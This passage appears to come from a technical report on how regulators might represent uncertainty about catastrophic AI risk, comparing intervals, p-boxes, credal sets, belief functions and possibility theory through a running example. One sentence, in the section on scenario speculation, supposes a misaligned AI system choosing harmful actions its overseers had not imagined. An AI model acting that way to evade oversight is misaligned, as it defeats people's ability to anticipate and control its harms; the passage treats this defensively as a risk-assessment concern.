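This is ten times the earlier upper end and a hundred times θ, while the lower end falls to 0. To reach the upper end, attackers would have to try in exactly the years when the safeguards have a gap, and always succeed. Assuming that they always succeed is extreme, but it is reasonable to worry that they would try in those years, because someone who discovers a gap has a reason to attack before the company closes it.

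Knowing that two events tend to occur together raises the lower bound on their joint probability to the product of their probabilities, but leaves the upper bound unchanged. For the first two steps in the example, this gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.1. To lower the upper bound to 0.01, the regulator would need evidence that attacks are no more likely when the safeguards are weak. That is hard to believe, because attackers look for weaknesses. Engineers have a similar problem with common causes, such as a fire that disables both a pump and its backup.

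Dependence matters far less when a regulator adds up separate routes to a catastrophe than when the catastrophe requires several events to happen together. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues give an example with three events of probability 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The probability that at least one happens is between 0.003 and 0.006, whatever the dependence. The probability that all three happen is between 0 and 0.001, and if they are independent it is 0.000000006. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore understate the probability of all three by a factor of more than 100,000.

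From here on, the running example takes the three figures as conditional on the earlier steps, so the crude range remains 0.0000001 to 0.01.

### P-boxes

A bare interval discards evidence about which values are more likely. If most of the regulator's evidence suggests that p is near the bottom of the interval, the endpoints don't show this.

A probability box, or p-box, can keep some of this evidence. A cumulative curve shows, for each value x, the probability that an uncertain quantity is x or less. An assessor who can't justify one curve may be able to justify two, and claim that the true curve F lies between them:

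F_low(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ F_high(x)

A plain interval is a p-box in which one curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the lower end of the range and the other at the upper end. If the two curves coincide, the p-box is an ordinary distribution.

Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, show how to build p-boxes from partial facts, such as the range of a quantity together with its mean, median or most common value. Suppose the regulator could also justify a median of 0.0001 for p. Half the probability then lies below 0.0001 and half above it, so the mean of p is at least

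0.5 × 0.0000001 + 0.5 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00005

and at most

0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.01 ≈ 0.005

This interval still contains θ, but its upper end is half what it was. If the regulator could justify a 91% chance that p is 0.0001 or less, the highest possible mean would be 0.91 × 0.0001 + 0.09 × 0.01, or just under 0.001. A rule based on the mean would then let the company release the model without anyone having to choose a complete distribution.

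P-boxes can also bound the result of a calculation when the dependence between its inputs is unknown. Ferson took two quantities whose distributions were fully known and asked how often their product would exceed 14. A standard simulation, which assumes independence, gave 6.5%. Without that assumption, the bounds were 0 and 25%, which makes the 6.5% look much less reliable.

### Credal sets

Some evidence doesn't fit into an interval or a p-box because it compares events. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, describes someone who makes three judgements about a football match: the home team is at least as likely not to win as to win, a win is at least as likely as a draw, and a draw is at least as likely as a loss. These judgements contain no numbers, but they rule out most distributions over the three results.

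A credal set keeps every distribution that the evidence allows. Formally it is a closed, convex set, where convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues have applied such sets to the design of AI regulation, in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026).) The lower and upper probabilities of an event A are the smallest and largest values that A receives from any member P of the set:

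lower(A) = min P(A)

upper(A) = max P(A)

The distribution that gives A the most gives its opposite the least, so each bound on A fixes a bound on the opposite. This relation is called conjugacy:

upper(A) = 1 − lower(not A)

In the running example, a catastrophe has a lower probability of 0.0000001 and an upper probability of 0.01. A year without one therefore has a lower probability of 0.99 and an upper probability of 0.9999999. The two lower probabilities sum to 0.9900001 rather than 1, so lower probability is non-additive, although every distribution in the set is additive.

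In the football example, the lower and upper probabilities are 1/3 and 1/2 for a win, 1/4 and 1/2 for a draw, and 0 and 1/3 for a loss. But these six numbers contain less information than the judgements behind them. They allow a distribution of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which the judgements rule out because it makes a draw likelier than a win. This matters if the person then learns that the home team didn't lose. The lower probability of a win becomes 1/2 under the full set, but only 2/5 under the set rebuilt from the six numbers.

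Evidence about AI models is often comparative too, so Walley's point applies to them. Suppose evaluators can bound the yearly risk from an old model and a new one only by the crude range, but are sure that the new one is at least as dangerous. Interval arithmetic puts the added risk between about −0.01 and 0.01, which still allows for the new model being safer. A credal set that includes the comparison puts it between 0 and about 0.01.

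Walley also argues that credal sets can represent situations that belief functions and possibility theory cannot. One example is two tosses of a coin that is fair each time, where the second toss may depend on the first in any way. In the credal set, heads has a probability of exactly 1/2 on each toss, and two heads can have any probability from 0 to 1/2, the range given by the Fréchet bounds. No belief function can have these values. The drawback of this generality is that large credal sets are harder to describe and compute with.

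### Buying and selling prices

The sure-loss argument requires a person to buy and sell each bet at the same price, but Walley allows the two prices to differ. In his interpretation, which Miranda sets out in detail, the lower probability of an event is the highest price a person would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which the person would sell one.

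An assessor with only the crude range would pay at most 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 million if the model leads to a catastrophe, and would sell the ticket for no less than $10,000. The assessor needn't trade at prices in between. A Bayesian who spread the probability evenly over the logarithm of p would buy or sell the same ticket at about $870.

Conjugacy follows from these prices. Someone who sells a $1 ticket on a catastrophe for 50 cents gains 50 cents if there is no catastrophe and loses 50 cents if there is one. Buying a $1 ticket on "no catastrophe" for 50 cents has the same payoffs, so a consistent person accepts both deals or neither.

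The assessor who gave a catastrophe a support of 0.2 and its opposite 0.5 faced a sure loss earlier only because those figures were also used as selling prices. On Walley's reading, they are only buying prices. The selling price of each ticket is $1 minus the buying price of the other, a relation called conjugacy, so the catastrophe ticket sells for 50 cents and its opposite for 80 cents. A bookmaker would have to pay $1.30 for both tickets to collect $1.

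An assessor's prices "avoid sure loss" if no combination of deals the assessor accepts is guaranteed to lose money. This holds exactly when at least one ordinary probability distribution satisfies all the stated bounds. Imprecise prices can fail this test, for example if an assessor would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a catastrophe happens and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't.

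Coherence is a stricter requirement. Suppose an assessor would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket on "the first catastrophe is biological" and up to 20 cents for one on "the first catastrophe is a cyberattack". Holding both tickets is the same as holding one on "either of these", so the assessor should be willing to pay at least 30 cents for that ticket. An assessor who would pay only 25 cents has overlooked a consequence of their own prices, although they aren't open to a sure loss. In terms of credal sets, lower probabilities are coherent if each equals the event's minimum probability over the distributions that satisfy all the stated bounds.

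This answers the charge that people with imprecise probabilities can be exploited, at least for bets considered together. Elga objects that they can still miss a sure gain. Suppose the assessor will pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a catastrophe happens, and up to 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. A bookmaker offers the first ticket for 40 cents, then the second for 55 cents. Both prices are above the assessor's limits, so the assessor may refuse each ticket, although the two together would have cost 95 cents and paid a dollar. The same assessor would accept them as a package. Whether refusing them one at a time is irrational depends on how people with credal sets should make decisions. For a regulator, this seems a much smaller problem than a sure loss, since few regulatory decisions come as pairs of bets that cancel out.

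Coherence does not ensure that the prices fit the evidence. An assessor who gives every open question a range from 0 to 1 is coherent, but those ranges are useless. Miranda treats fit with the evidence as a separate kind of rationality, which imprecision is meant to serve.

### Ranges that widen

Intervals can approach that extreme through ordinary calculation. In the running example, the first two factors each span a factor of ten and the third spans a factor of a thousand, so p spans a factor of 100,000. Two more steps, each spanning a factor of ten, would widen p's span to a factor of ten million.

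Some of the widening can come from the way the calculation is done. Suppose two independent safeguards fail with probabilities a, between 0.2 and 0.4, and b, between 0.3 and 0.5. The probability that at least one fails is a + b − ab. Working through this formula term by term gives a range of 0.3 to 0.84. The equivalent formula 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) gives 0.44 to 0.7. The first range is too wide because a and b each appear twice, and the calculation lets each take a high value in one place and a low value in the other. Ferson and colleagues advise rearranging formulas so that each quantity appears once. If this is impossible, an analyst can cut the intervals into small pieces, do the calculation for each piece and join the results.

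No rearrangement will narrow the crude range, however, because each factor already appears only once. A Bayesian would object that p can be 0.01 only if all three factors are at their worst together. If the errors in the three estimates are unrelated, this is unlikely, and treating it the same as every other possibility exaggerates the danger. But the estimates may come from the same experts, who may share a mistaken picture of what attackers can do, and then the errors would tend to go in the same direction. The assessor needs evidence about the errors before using this argument to narrow the range.

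A wide range shows where more knowledge is needed. The third step accounts for three of the five factors of ten in the crude range, and so for most of the ignorance. In practice, some ranges stay wide or even widen as new evidence arrives.

### Where the endpoints come from

The other common objection is that an interval replaces one unjustified number with two. Someone who can't say whether p is 0.0002 or 0.002 may be just as unable to justify an upper bound of 0.01.

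In some fields the endpoints have an obvious source. An instrument that is accurate to within a known margin, for example, supplies an interval with every reading. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2007) deal with such measurements in *Experimental Uncertainty Estimation and Statistics for Data Having Interval Uncertainty*, where they thank the statistician Anthony O'Hagan for challenging them to say where intervals come from. An interval for the chance that a capable attacker will try can't come from this source, because no instrument measures that chance.

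In their 2003 study of p-boxes, Ferson and colleagues warn against treating the largest observed value as the largest possible one, since a small sample seldom contains the extremes. In an example with 15 measurements, the upper bound on the mean was 30.3 when they assumed that no value could exceed the largest one observed. This bound rose linearly as the assumed maximum increased, while the lower bound did not change. They recommend repeating the calculation with different endpoints in such cases to find out which ones the result depends on.

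In the running example, with a prior spread evenly over the logarithm of p, raising the lower limit from one in ten million to one in a million changed the verdict. With intervals, the same change leaves the upper end at 0.01 and θ still inside the range, so the verdict stays the same. For the whole range to fall to θ or below, the highest value for one of the three steps would have to be ten times lower. Good evidence that safeguards fail against at most 1% of capable attackers would justify that reduction. A regulator can therefore concentrate on the three upper limits, which are easier to question than the shape of a distribution.

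A harder problem is that an interval excludes everything outside it. The crude range treats a p of 0.0099 as possible and a p of 0.0101 as impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains that, in Levi's theory, every inference takes some statements for granted. Someone who draws marbles from an urn to learn its contents assumes that they can recognise the colours. An interval's endpoints are taken for granted in the same way, but "a capable attacker tries with a probability of at most 0.1 a year" is much less secure than a judgement about a marble's colour.

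A regulator who doubts such a limit can raise it, but doubts about whether the analysis covers every route to harm have no natural stopping point short of 1. A credal set can express the doubt more moderately, by requiring only that at least 90% of the probability lies within the crude range and allowing the rest to lie anywhere. The upper probability of a catastrophe is then

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

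This is more than a hundred times θ, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% about which the regulator knows nothing.

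## The case for belief functions

The last calculation put 90% of the regulator's confidence on a range for p and 10% on no particular range. Belief functions start from splits like this. An assessor divides a total weight of 1 among statements that can be as precise or as vague as the evidence, without dividing a vague statement's weight among the more precise statements it covers.

### From Dempster to Shafer

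The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics behind belief functions in the 1960s, while looking for ways to draw conclusions from data without a prior. In *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967), he started with ordinary probabilities for the answers to one question and linked each answer to a set of answers to another question.

The graded evidence in the running example fits this pattern. The first question is how much of a risk analysis is sound, and the second is the value of p.

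| State of the analysis | Probability | What follows about p |
|---|---|---|
| Its detailed results are sound | 0.6 | between 0.00001 and 0.0001 |
| Only its outer bounds are sound | 0.3 | between 0.0000001 and 0.01 |
| It missed something important | 0.1 | between 0 and 1 |

The probabilities in the middle column are additive, but each applies to a range of values for p. A statement about p therefore has both a lower and an upper probability. The lower is the total probability of the states that guarantee the statement, and the upper is the total probability of the states that allow it. Dempster (1968), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Generated by a Random Closed Interval*, applied the same idea to intervals for an unknown probability.

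Glenn Shafer studied Dempster's articles as a doctoral student. Shafer (2016) recalls in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* that he found the rules of probability convincing for objective chances but not for degrees of belief. His 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, started from the division of belief itself and renamed Dempster's lower probability "belief". On this reading, the 0.6 is the share of belief we commit to the narrow range based on the evidence, and it doesn't have to come from a random process.

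### Mass, belief and plausibility

A mass function m assigns weights to sets of outcomes. The weights sum to 1, and in Shafer's version the empty set gets none. A focal set is any set with positive mass. Its mass supports the claim that the truth lies somewhere in the set, without favouring any part of it. Mass on the set of all outcomes supports nothing more specific, so it expresses ignorance. A mass function that puts all its weight on that set is called vacuous.

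The belief in a statement A is the total mass that implies it, and its plausibility is the total mass that doesn't contradict it:

Bel(A) = sum of m(E) over all focal sets E that lie inside A

Pl(A) = sum of m(E) over all focal sets E that overlap A

A focal set fails to overlap A only if it lies inside the opposite of A, so

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, gives the example of a murder witness who says that the killer is a man and is reliable with a probability of 0.7. Someone who had considered a male and a female killer equally likely would calculate the probability of a man as

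0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85

A belief function assigns 0.7 to "a man" and 0.3 to "a man or a woman", because an unreliable witness provides no information about the killer's sex. The belief that the killer is a man is 0.7 and the plausibility is 1. For a woman, the belief is 0 and the plausibility is 0.3. Smets would accept the additional 0.15 in the probability calculation only if a random process had picked the killer from a population that was half male.

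Ordinary probability is the case in which every focal set contains a single outcome. The belief and plausibility of an event A differ only when some focal set lies partly inside A and partly outside it. A set with one outcome cannot do this, so belief and plausibility are equal, and both are additive. An assessor with good frequency data can therefore use ordinary probabilities within the theory.

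### No evidence of harm, and evidence of no harm

Suppose a regulator is assessing whether two AI models could help with biological weapons. Nobody has tested the first model for this ability. Skilled evaluators have spent months testing the second and found no sign of it. The regulator trusts them enough to assign a mass of 0.9 to "not dangerous" and the remaining 0.1 to the whole space, "dangerous or not dangerous" (the figures are invented).

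| | Belief in "dangerous" | Belief in "not dangerous" | Plausibility of "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tested model | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A company could truthfully say of either model that it has no evidence of harm, but it has evidence of safety only for the second. A single probability cannot represent this difference, because the probabilities of "dangerous" and "not dangerous" must add up to 1, so assigning 0 to the first means assigning 1 to the other.

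Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, make the same point with two coins. One is completely unfamiliar, and the other has been flipped a million times and landed heads half the time. The probability of heads is 1/2 for both. With belief functions, heads and tails each have a belief of 0 for the first coin and 0.5 for the second. The uncertainty about the first coin is largely epistemic, while the uncertainty about the second is aleatory.

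A Bayesian can also separate the two cases with a distribution over the coin's chance of heads, which would be wide for the first coin and very narrow for the second. The criticism therefore applies only to reporting a single number. But the Bayesian still has to choose a shape for the wide distribution, and the three shapes tried on the crude range gave means that differed by a factor of more than 4,000.

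Smets argues that no probability distribution can express total ignorance. Imagine three pieces of paper, A, B and C, each with a statement on it that you cannot see. Exactly one of the statements is true. By symmetry, you should believe each of them to the same degree, a. Smets adds that you have no reason to believe "A or B" more than C, so its degree of belief should also be a. The belief in "A or B" must be at least the sum of the beliefs in A and in B, which gives

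a ≥ a + a

This holds only if a is 0. Probabilities can't satisfy both conditions, because each paper would have to get 1/3 and "A or B" would have to get 2/3.

A Bayesian would reject the second condition, since "A or B" covers two papers out of three. Smets and the Bayesian disagree about whether the number of papers counts as evidence. Smets's view seems more convincing when the list of alternatives is arbitrary. An analyst could divide the routes to an AI catastrophe into five categories or fifty, and the likelihood of a cyberattack shouldn't depend on that choice.

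### The graded evidence

None of the three ranges in the graded evidence lies entirely above the threshold θ = 0.001. The crude range and the range from 0 to 1 both extend above it, and only the narrow range lies entirely below it. Therefore

Bel(p > θ) = 0

Pl(p > θ) = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4

Bel(p ≤ θ) = 0.6

A mass of 0.6 supports the claim that the AI model is within the limit, none supports the claim that it exceeds it, and the remaining 0.4 is compatible with either. Dubois and Guyonnet describe results of the same form in environmental risk assessment, where belief and plausibility bound the probability that a risk exceeds a threshold.

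The regulator can't compare the 0.4 with θ, because θ is a limit on p and 0.4 is the plausibility that p exceeds that limit. A rule based on plausibility would need a second limit, for example that the plausibility that p exceeds θ must be below 0.05.

The mean of p, which is the probability of a catastrophe in the coming year, can be compared with θ directly. It is lowest if the mass on each range sits at the bottom of that range:

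0.6 × 0.00001 + 0.3 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 0.000006

It is highest if the mass sits at the top:

0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.103

The upper end is about a hundred times θ, and 97% of it comes from the mass of 0.1 assigned to total ignorance, so better data on the known routes to harm would hardly change it. Even if the contributions from the other two ranges fell by half, the upper end would still be about 0.102.

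This problem applies to catastrophic risks in general, because any mass on the range from 0 to 1, which represents total ignorance, adds its full amount to the highest possible mean. A regulator who requires that mean to be below 0.001 can approve a model only if the mass on total ignorance is below 0.001. With ONR's limit of 1 in 100,000 for accidents that kill 100 people or more, it would have to be below 0.00001. It is hard to imagine a risk analysis of a frontier AI model that deserves so much trust. A rule based on the highest mean would therefore effectively ban any model whose assessor admits a realistic chance of having missed something.

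One option is to discard the mass that represents ignorance. In *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals*, a guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Skau, Bowers and colleagues (2025) note that when an analyst reduces masses on intervals to a single curve, it can be better to remove the unbounded intervals and rescale the rest. Their examples concern amounts of rain and snow. Doing the same with the range from 0 to 1 in the running example would lower the highest mean to about 0.0034, but it would also remove the possibility a regulator of catastrophic risks has most reason to worry about.

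A more defensible step is to question the upper limit of 1, which allows for a catastrophe being certain within a year if the analysis missed something. If the regulator could justify a limit of 0.05 even for that case, the highest mean would be about 0.008, much lower than 0.103 but still eight times θ.

The plausibility of exceeding θ depends less on total ignorance, which accounts for only a quarter of the 0.4. Evidence that the crude range should end at 0.001 would reduce that plausibility to 0.1. However, plausibility doesn't reflect how far above θ p might be, so a possible 0.002 counts the same as a possible 0.5.

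### Outcomes that nobody has listed

In the running example, every possible value of p lies between 0 and 1, so the list of values is complete. A route to harm that nobody has thought of appears only as ignorance about p. But risk models usually start from lists of scenarios, which can be incomplete.

Precise probabilities, credal sets, mass functions and possibility distributions all assign numbers to outcomes, or sets of outcomes, from a list that someone has to specify. An analyst can always add "all other possibilities" to the list, but Dubois and Prade find it unconvincing to give that entry the same probability as each of the others. A mass function can instead give it a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. This is a more honest way to express ignorance, but it doesn't help anyone work out what the entry contains.

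Smets's transferable belief model relaxes the requirement that the empty set have zero mass. Mass on the empty set can mean that the truth lies outside the list of outcomes, which Smets calls the open-world assumption. Smets (1990) had earlier examined how open and closed lists affect how beliefs change with new information. The model is named for the way mass moves when new information rules out some outcomes. In the murder example, if Phil and Tom are the only male suspects and Phil turns out to be innocent, the 0.7 on "Phil or Tom" transfers to Tom.

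Suppose investigators list a biological attack, a cyberattack and a loss of control over an AI system as possible causes of a catastrophe. They put a mass of 0.5 on a biological attack, 0.3 on "a biological attack or a cyberattack" and 0.2 on the empty set. The plausibility of a biological attack is then 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 supports none of the listed causes. If the investigators assumed the list was complete, they would have to discard the 0.2 and divide the other masses by 0.8. This would raise the belief in a biological attack from 0.5 to 0.625 only because they had ruled out unlisted causes.

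In Smets's model, mass on the empty set can mean either that an outcome is missing or that sources, such as two experts, contradict each other. A regulator who sees a value of 0.2 may not know which it reflects. Skau and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by keeping that mass at 0 and allowing mass on statements such as "anything except snow", which covers kinds of weather that nobody has named. For AI, the corresponding statement might be "anything except a cyberattack".

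Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that listing the possible outcomes is the central difficulty for frontier AI. They contrast this with medicine, where a regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to detect it and count cases. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the vocabulary and reporting systems for this. Carpenter and colleagues consider it impossible to anticipate every way AI could cause extreme harm, and they warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

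They propose to extend the list through repeated rounds of storytelling and estimation. They base this on an exercise in which the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asks insurers to estimate their losses from a detailed fictional attack. One such attack was a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, containing 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium. For AI, an agency would write an equally specific account of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The agency would then update its estimate of the total risk, publish the results and write another scenario.

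The separation is there to limit exaggeration, because underwriters who didn't write a frightening story can more easily give it a low probability. Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an analyst loses by not speculating. If such an analyst would happen to think of a given risk with probability π, their estimate of the expected loss falls short on average by

(1 − π) × frequency × average loss

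With invented figures of π = 0.25, one event in 1,000 years and a loss of $100 billion, the shortfall is $75 million a year. This calculation assumes the underwriters are right on average, which is very hard to check for events that have never happened.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to imagine scenarios similar to those they already know. A misaligned AI system might also choose harmful actions that its overseers had not imagined, so they suggest keeping some scenarios secret. Their estimate leaves out scenarios that nobody has imagined, and they warn that analysts who speculate about these may become overconfident about them.

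They don't use belief functions, but a regulator could represent the remainder, 0.1 in the running example, as mass on the whole range of p. It's unclear how much a round of speculation should reduce this mass. Twenty scenarios that add nothing new would be some reason to lower it, but a plausible scenario that surprised everyone would be a reason to raise it, because it would suggest that the analysts had overlooked others. The 0.1 would have to fall at least a hundredfold to bring the highest mean below θ, and writing scenarios could hardly justify that.

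### Where the masses come from

Critics can fairly ask why the narrow range should get 0.6 and not 0.5 or 0.7. Shafer advises breaking the evidence into items simple enough to judge separately. Each item supports one statement to some degree and leaves the rest of the belief uncommitted, and the assessor then combines the items. He tried this on his house in Kansas to find out which of two rooms was the original building, using evidence from the ceiling, the crawl space, conversations with neighbours and his knowledge of how people in Kansas did things.

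Masses can also come from the reliability of whoever supplies the evidence. Under a rule called discounting, given by Skau and colleagues, the assessor multiplies every mass by the source's reliability, r, and adds 1 − r to the mass on the whole space, which represents ignorance. The graded evidence could have arisen this way. If analysts put 2/3 on the narrow range and 1/3 on the crude range, and the regulator gives their work a reliability of 0.9, the masses become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a reliability of 0.8, the mass on the whole space doubles to 0.2, and the highest mean rises to about 0.2.

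These methods replace one large judgement with several smaller ones that are easier to question. Shafer concedes that the smaller judgements are still "in the last analysis, a product of intuition", but so are Bayesian priors and the endpoints of intervals. Breaking up the evidence also requires items that don't share uncertainties, so two safety tests that rely on the same benchmark would not count as separate items.

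### What a degree of belief means

Walley defines lower probabilities as buying prices, and several reviewers of Shafer's book interpreted belief in a similar way. This is mathematically possible because every belief function corresponds to a credal set containing all the distributions that give each event at least its degree of belief. But Shafer regards lower probabilities as a different theory. He interprets degrees of belief by comparing evidence with imaginary standard cases. A belief of 0.6 means that the evidence is about as strong as the word of a witness who has a 0.6 probability of being reliable.

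Shafer compares more complicated evidence to a coded message. The sender picks one of several codes at random, with known probabilities, and uses it to encode the message. The receiver sees the encoded message but doesn't know which code the sender used, and the message would mean something different under each. The mass on each meaning is the probability of the code that yields that meaning.

These comparisons are harder for a regulator to apply than prices. Two officials may disagree about whether a test report is like a witness with a reliability of 0.6 or 0.8, and it isn't obvious what could settle the disagreement. But Shafer claims less for his theory than many Bayesians claim for theirs. He treats both theories as tools that may or may not produce a persuasive argument in a given case, and he doesn't think rationality requires either.

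Smets answers the sure-loss argument by distinguishing holding a belief from betting on it. People can hold beliefs as belief functions and convert them into ordinary probabilities when they have to make a decision. A bookmaker would see only the converted figures, which obey the rules of probability. This protects belief functions from the argument, but it means conceding that the final decision depends on a single probability.

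### The number of sets

A list of N outcomes has 2^N subsets, and a mass function could put weight on any of them. Ten outcomes have 1,024 subsets and twenty have more than a million, which is too many masses for anyone to assess one at a time. A probability distribution over twenty outcomes needs only 19 numbers.

In practice, an assessor needs to specify only the focal sets, and the running example has three. Smets's principle of minimal commitment also reduces the work by giving no set more support than the evidence justifies. In his example, someone knows only that the belief in a is 0.3 and the belief in "b or c" is 0.5, so the remaining 0.2 goes to "a, b or c". An expert on AI risk could likewise give a single figure, such as a belief of 0.6 that p is at most 0.0001, and assign the other 0.4 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The principle doesn't always give a unique answer, and Smets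 says the assessor then needs further criteria.

Mass functions are simpler still when their focal sets are nested, like the three ranges in the graded evidence. Dubois and Prade show that a single curve, giving the plausibility of each individual outcome, is then enough to recover all the masses.

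## The case for possibility theory

Possibility theory describes evidence with a single curve that grades each outcome from 0 to 1 by how compatible it is with present knowledge. The grades don't have to sum to 1, so an assessor can add a new scenario without lowering the grades of the others.

### From surprise to possibility

The economist G. L. S. Shackle set out the idea in 1949 for one-off decisions, such as whether to start a business. He asked people how surprised they would be if an outcome happened, instead of how strongly they believed in it. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) describes a scale from 0, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to 10, for one that seems impossible.

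Shackle was concerned with outcomes that nobody had listed. In probability theory, an entry for "anything else" needs a share of the total probability. If that share is too small, the analyst must take probability from the listed outcomes to make room for new ones. Derbyshire adds that people tend to underestimate the probability of such entries. Someone may think they are unlikely to be late tomorrow, yet give a much higher total probability to oversleeping, heavy traffic and meeting a friend on the way. With degrees of surprise, by contrast, any number of rival outcomes can have a surprise of 0.

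However, the assessor still has to grade how surprising "anything else" would be. Under Shackle's axioms, finding a statement false is as surprising as the least surprising of its rivals. So if an unlisted outcome would not be surprising at all, the assessor cannot be even slightly certain that the truth is on the list.

Lotfi Zadeh, who founded fuzzy set theory, arrived at graded possibility independently in 1978 while modelling vague statements such as "Mary is young". Dubois and Prade trace this history in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*. Their 1988 book developed the theory around two measures, possibility and necessity.

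### Possibility and necessity

A possibility distribution π gives every outcome a grade, from 0 for impossible to 1 for fully possible. At least one outcome must have the grade 1. The possibility of an event A is the highest grade among its outcomes, and its necessity measures how far present knowledge excludes the opposite:

Π(A) = max π(x) over all outcomes x in A

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

Suppose an expert rates surprise from 0 to 10 and gives 0 to a year without a catastrophe, 5 to a catastrophe caused by a cyberattack, 7 to one caused by a biological attack and 8 to one caused by a loss of control over an AI system. Dividing each rating by 10 and subtracting the result from 1 gives possibilities of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The possibility of a catastrophe from any of the three causes is 0.5, the highest of the three, so a year without one has a necessity of 0.5.

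A possibility of 1 means only that an event would be unsurprising, so an event and its opposite can both have it. For an AI model that nobody has tested, "dangerous" and "not dangerous" each have a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0, which is how the theory expresses total ignorance. A company that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability is making a similar statement.

However, the theory cannot express partial support for both an event and its opposite. If an event has a necessity above 0, its opposite is less than fully possible, so the event itself must have a possibility of 1 and its opposite a necessity of 0. The assessor in an earlier example, who gave a support of 0.2 to a catastrophe and 0.5 to its opposite, could not express this in possibility theory. The theory also cannot distinguish the much-flipped coin described earlier from the unfamiliar one if both sides of each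 coin are fully possible.

### The graded evidence

Dubois and Prade give a rule for statements of the form "A is certain to degree α". Every outcome in A gets a possibility of 1, and every other outcome gets 1 − α. The graded evidence in the running example amounts to two such statements, that p lies in the narrow range with certainty 0.6 and in the crude range with certainty 0.9. The first limits the possibility of any value outside the narrow range to 0.4, and the second limits it to 0.1 outside the crude range.

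| Value of p | Possibility |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 |
| Elsewhere from 0.0000001 to 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Below 0.0000001 or above 0.01 | 0.1 |

The values above θ = 0.001 have grades of 0.4 or 0.1, so

Π(p > θ) = max(0.4, 0.1) = 0.4

N(p ≤ θ) = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6

Compliance with the limit is fully possible, so exceeding it has a necessity of 0. With only the crude evidence, every value in the crude range has a possibility of 1, so complying with the limit and exceeding it are both fully possible, and both have a necessity of 0.

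The figures of 0.4 and 0.6 are the same as the plausibility and belief in the previous section, because the ranges in the graded evidence are nested. With nested ranges, the plausibility of "A or B" is always the larger of the two plausibilities, which is the maximum rule of possibility theory. Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001), in *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory*, cite Shafer's proof that the rule holds only when the focal sets are nested. Subtracting each grade from the next higher one recovers the masses:

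1 − 0.4 = 0.6

0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3

0.1 − 0 = 0.1

The highest mean of p is therefore also the same, and possibility theory is no better at handling the mass on total ignorance.

Belief functions and possibility theory give different results when the evidence conflicts. Suppose a regulator trusts two studies equally. One puts p between 0.00001 and 0.0001, and the other puts it between 0.002 and 0.01. A mass function gives each range 0.5, so the belief that the AI model complies and the belief that it exceeds the threshold are both 0.5. A possibility distribution has to make at least one range fully possible. If the regulator gives both a grade of 1, the result is the same as total ignorance about whether the model complies. If only one gets a grade of 1, the distribution favours one study for no reason.

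Dubois and colleagues also note that Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine belief functions, does not keep the focal sets nested. The theories can therefore give different results when a regulator merges several opinions, even if each opinion's focal sets are nested.

### A ranking or an upper bound

On the ordinal reading, only the order of the grades matters. An assessor could use labels such as "impossible", "barely possible", "quite possible" and "fully possible", and the rules for maximum and opposite would still work. In the running example, the 0.4 would mean only that values above θ are less possible than those in the narrow range and more possible than those outside the crude range. A regulator can't compare such a grade with a probability of 0.001, but could set a limit on the same scale, for example by withholding any AI model for which a catastrophe is more than "barely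 possible".

On the numerical reading, possibility is an upper bound on probability and necessity is a lower bound:

N(A) ≤ P(A) ≤ Π(A)

A possibility distribution therefore defines a credal set, as a belief function does. The grades can come from nested intervals with different degrees of confidence. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (2008) recommends such intervals for modelling an expert's opinion about a poorly known quantity.

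Statisticians usually report one confidence interval, often at 95% by convention. Dubois and colleagues keep the intervals at every confidence level. The possibility of a value at the edge of an interval is one minus that interval's confidence level. In an invented example, evaluators estimate that a model completes 5% of a set of harmful tasks, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points and errors that follow a bell curve. The 50% interval runs from about 4% to 6%, so the values at its edges have a possibility of 0.5. The 95% interval runs from about 2.1% to 7.9%, and its edges have a possibility of 0.05. A success rate above 8% has a possibility of about 0.046, twice its probability of about 0.023 under the bell curve. The possibility is higher because it also includes the probability of rates below 2%, which are equally far from the estimate.

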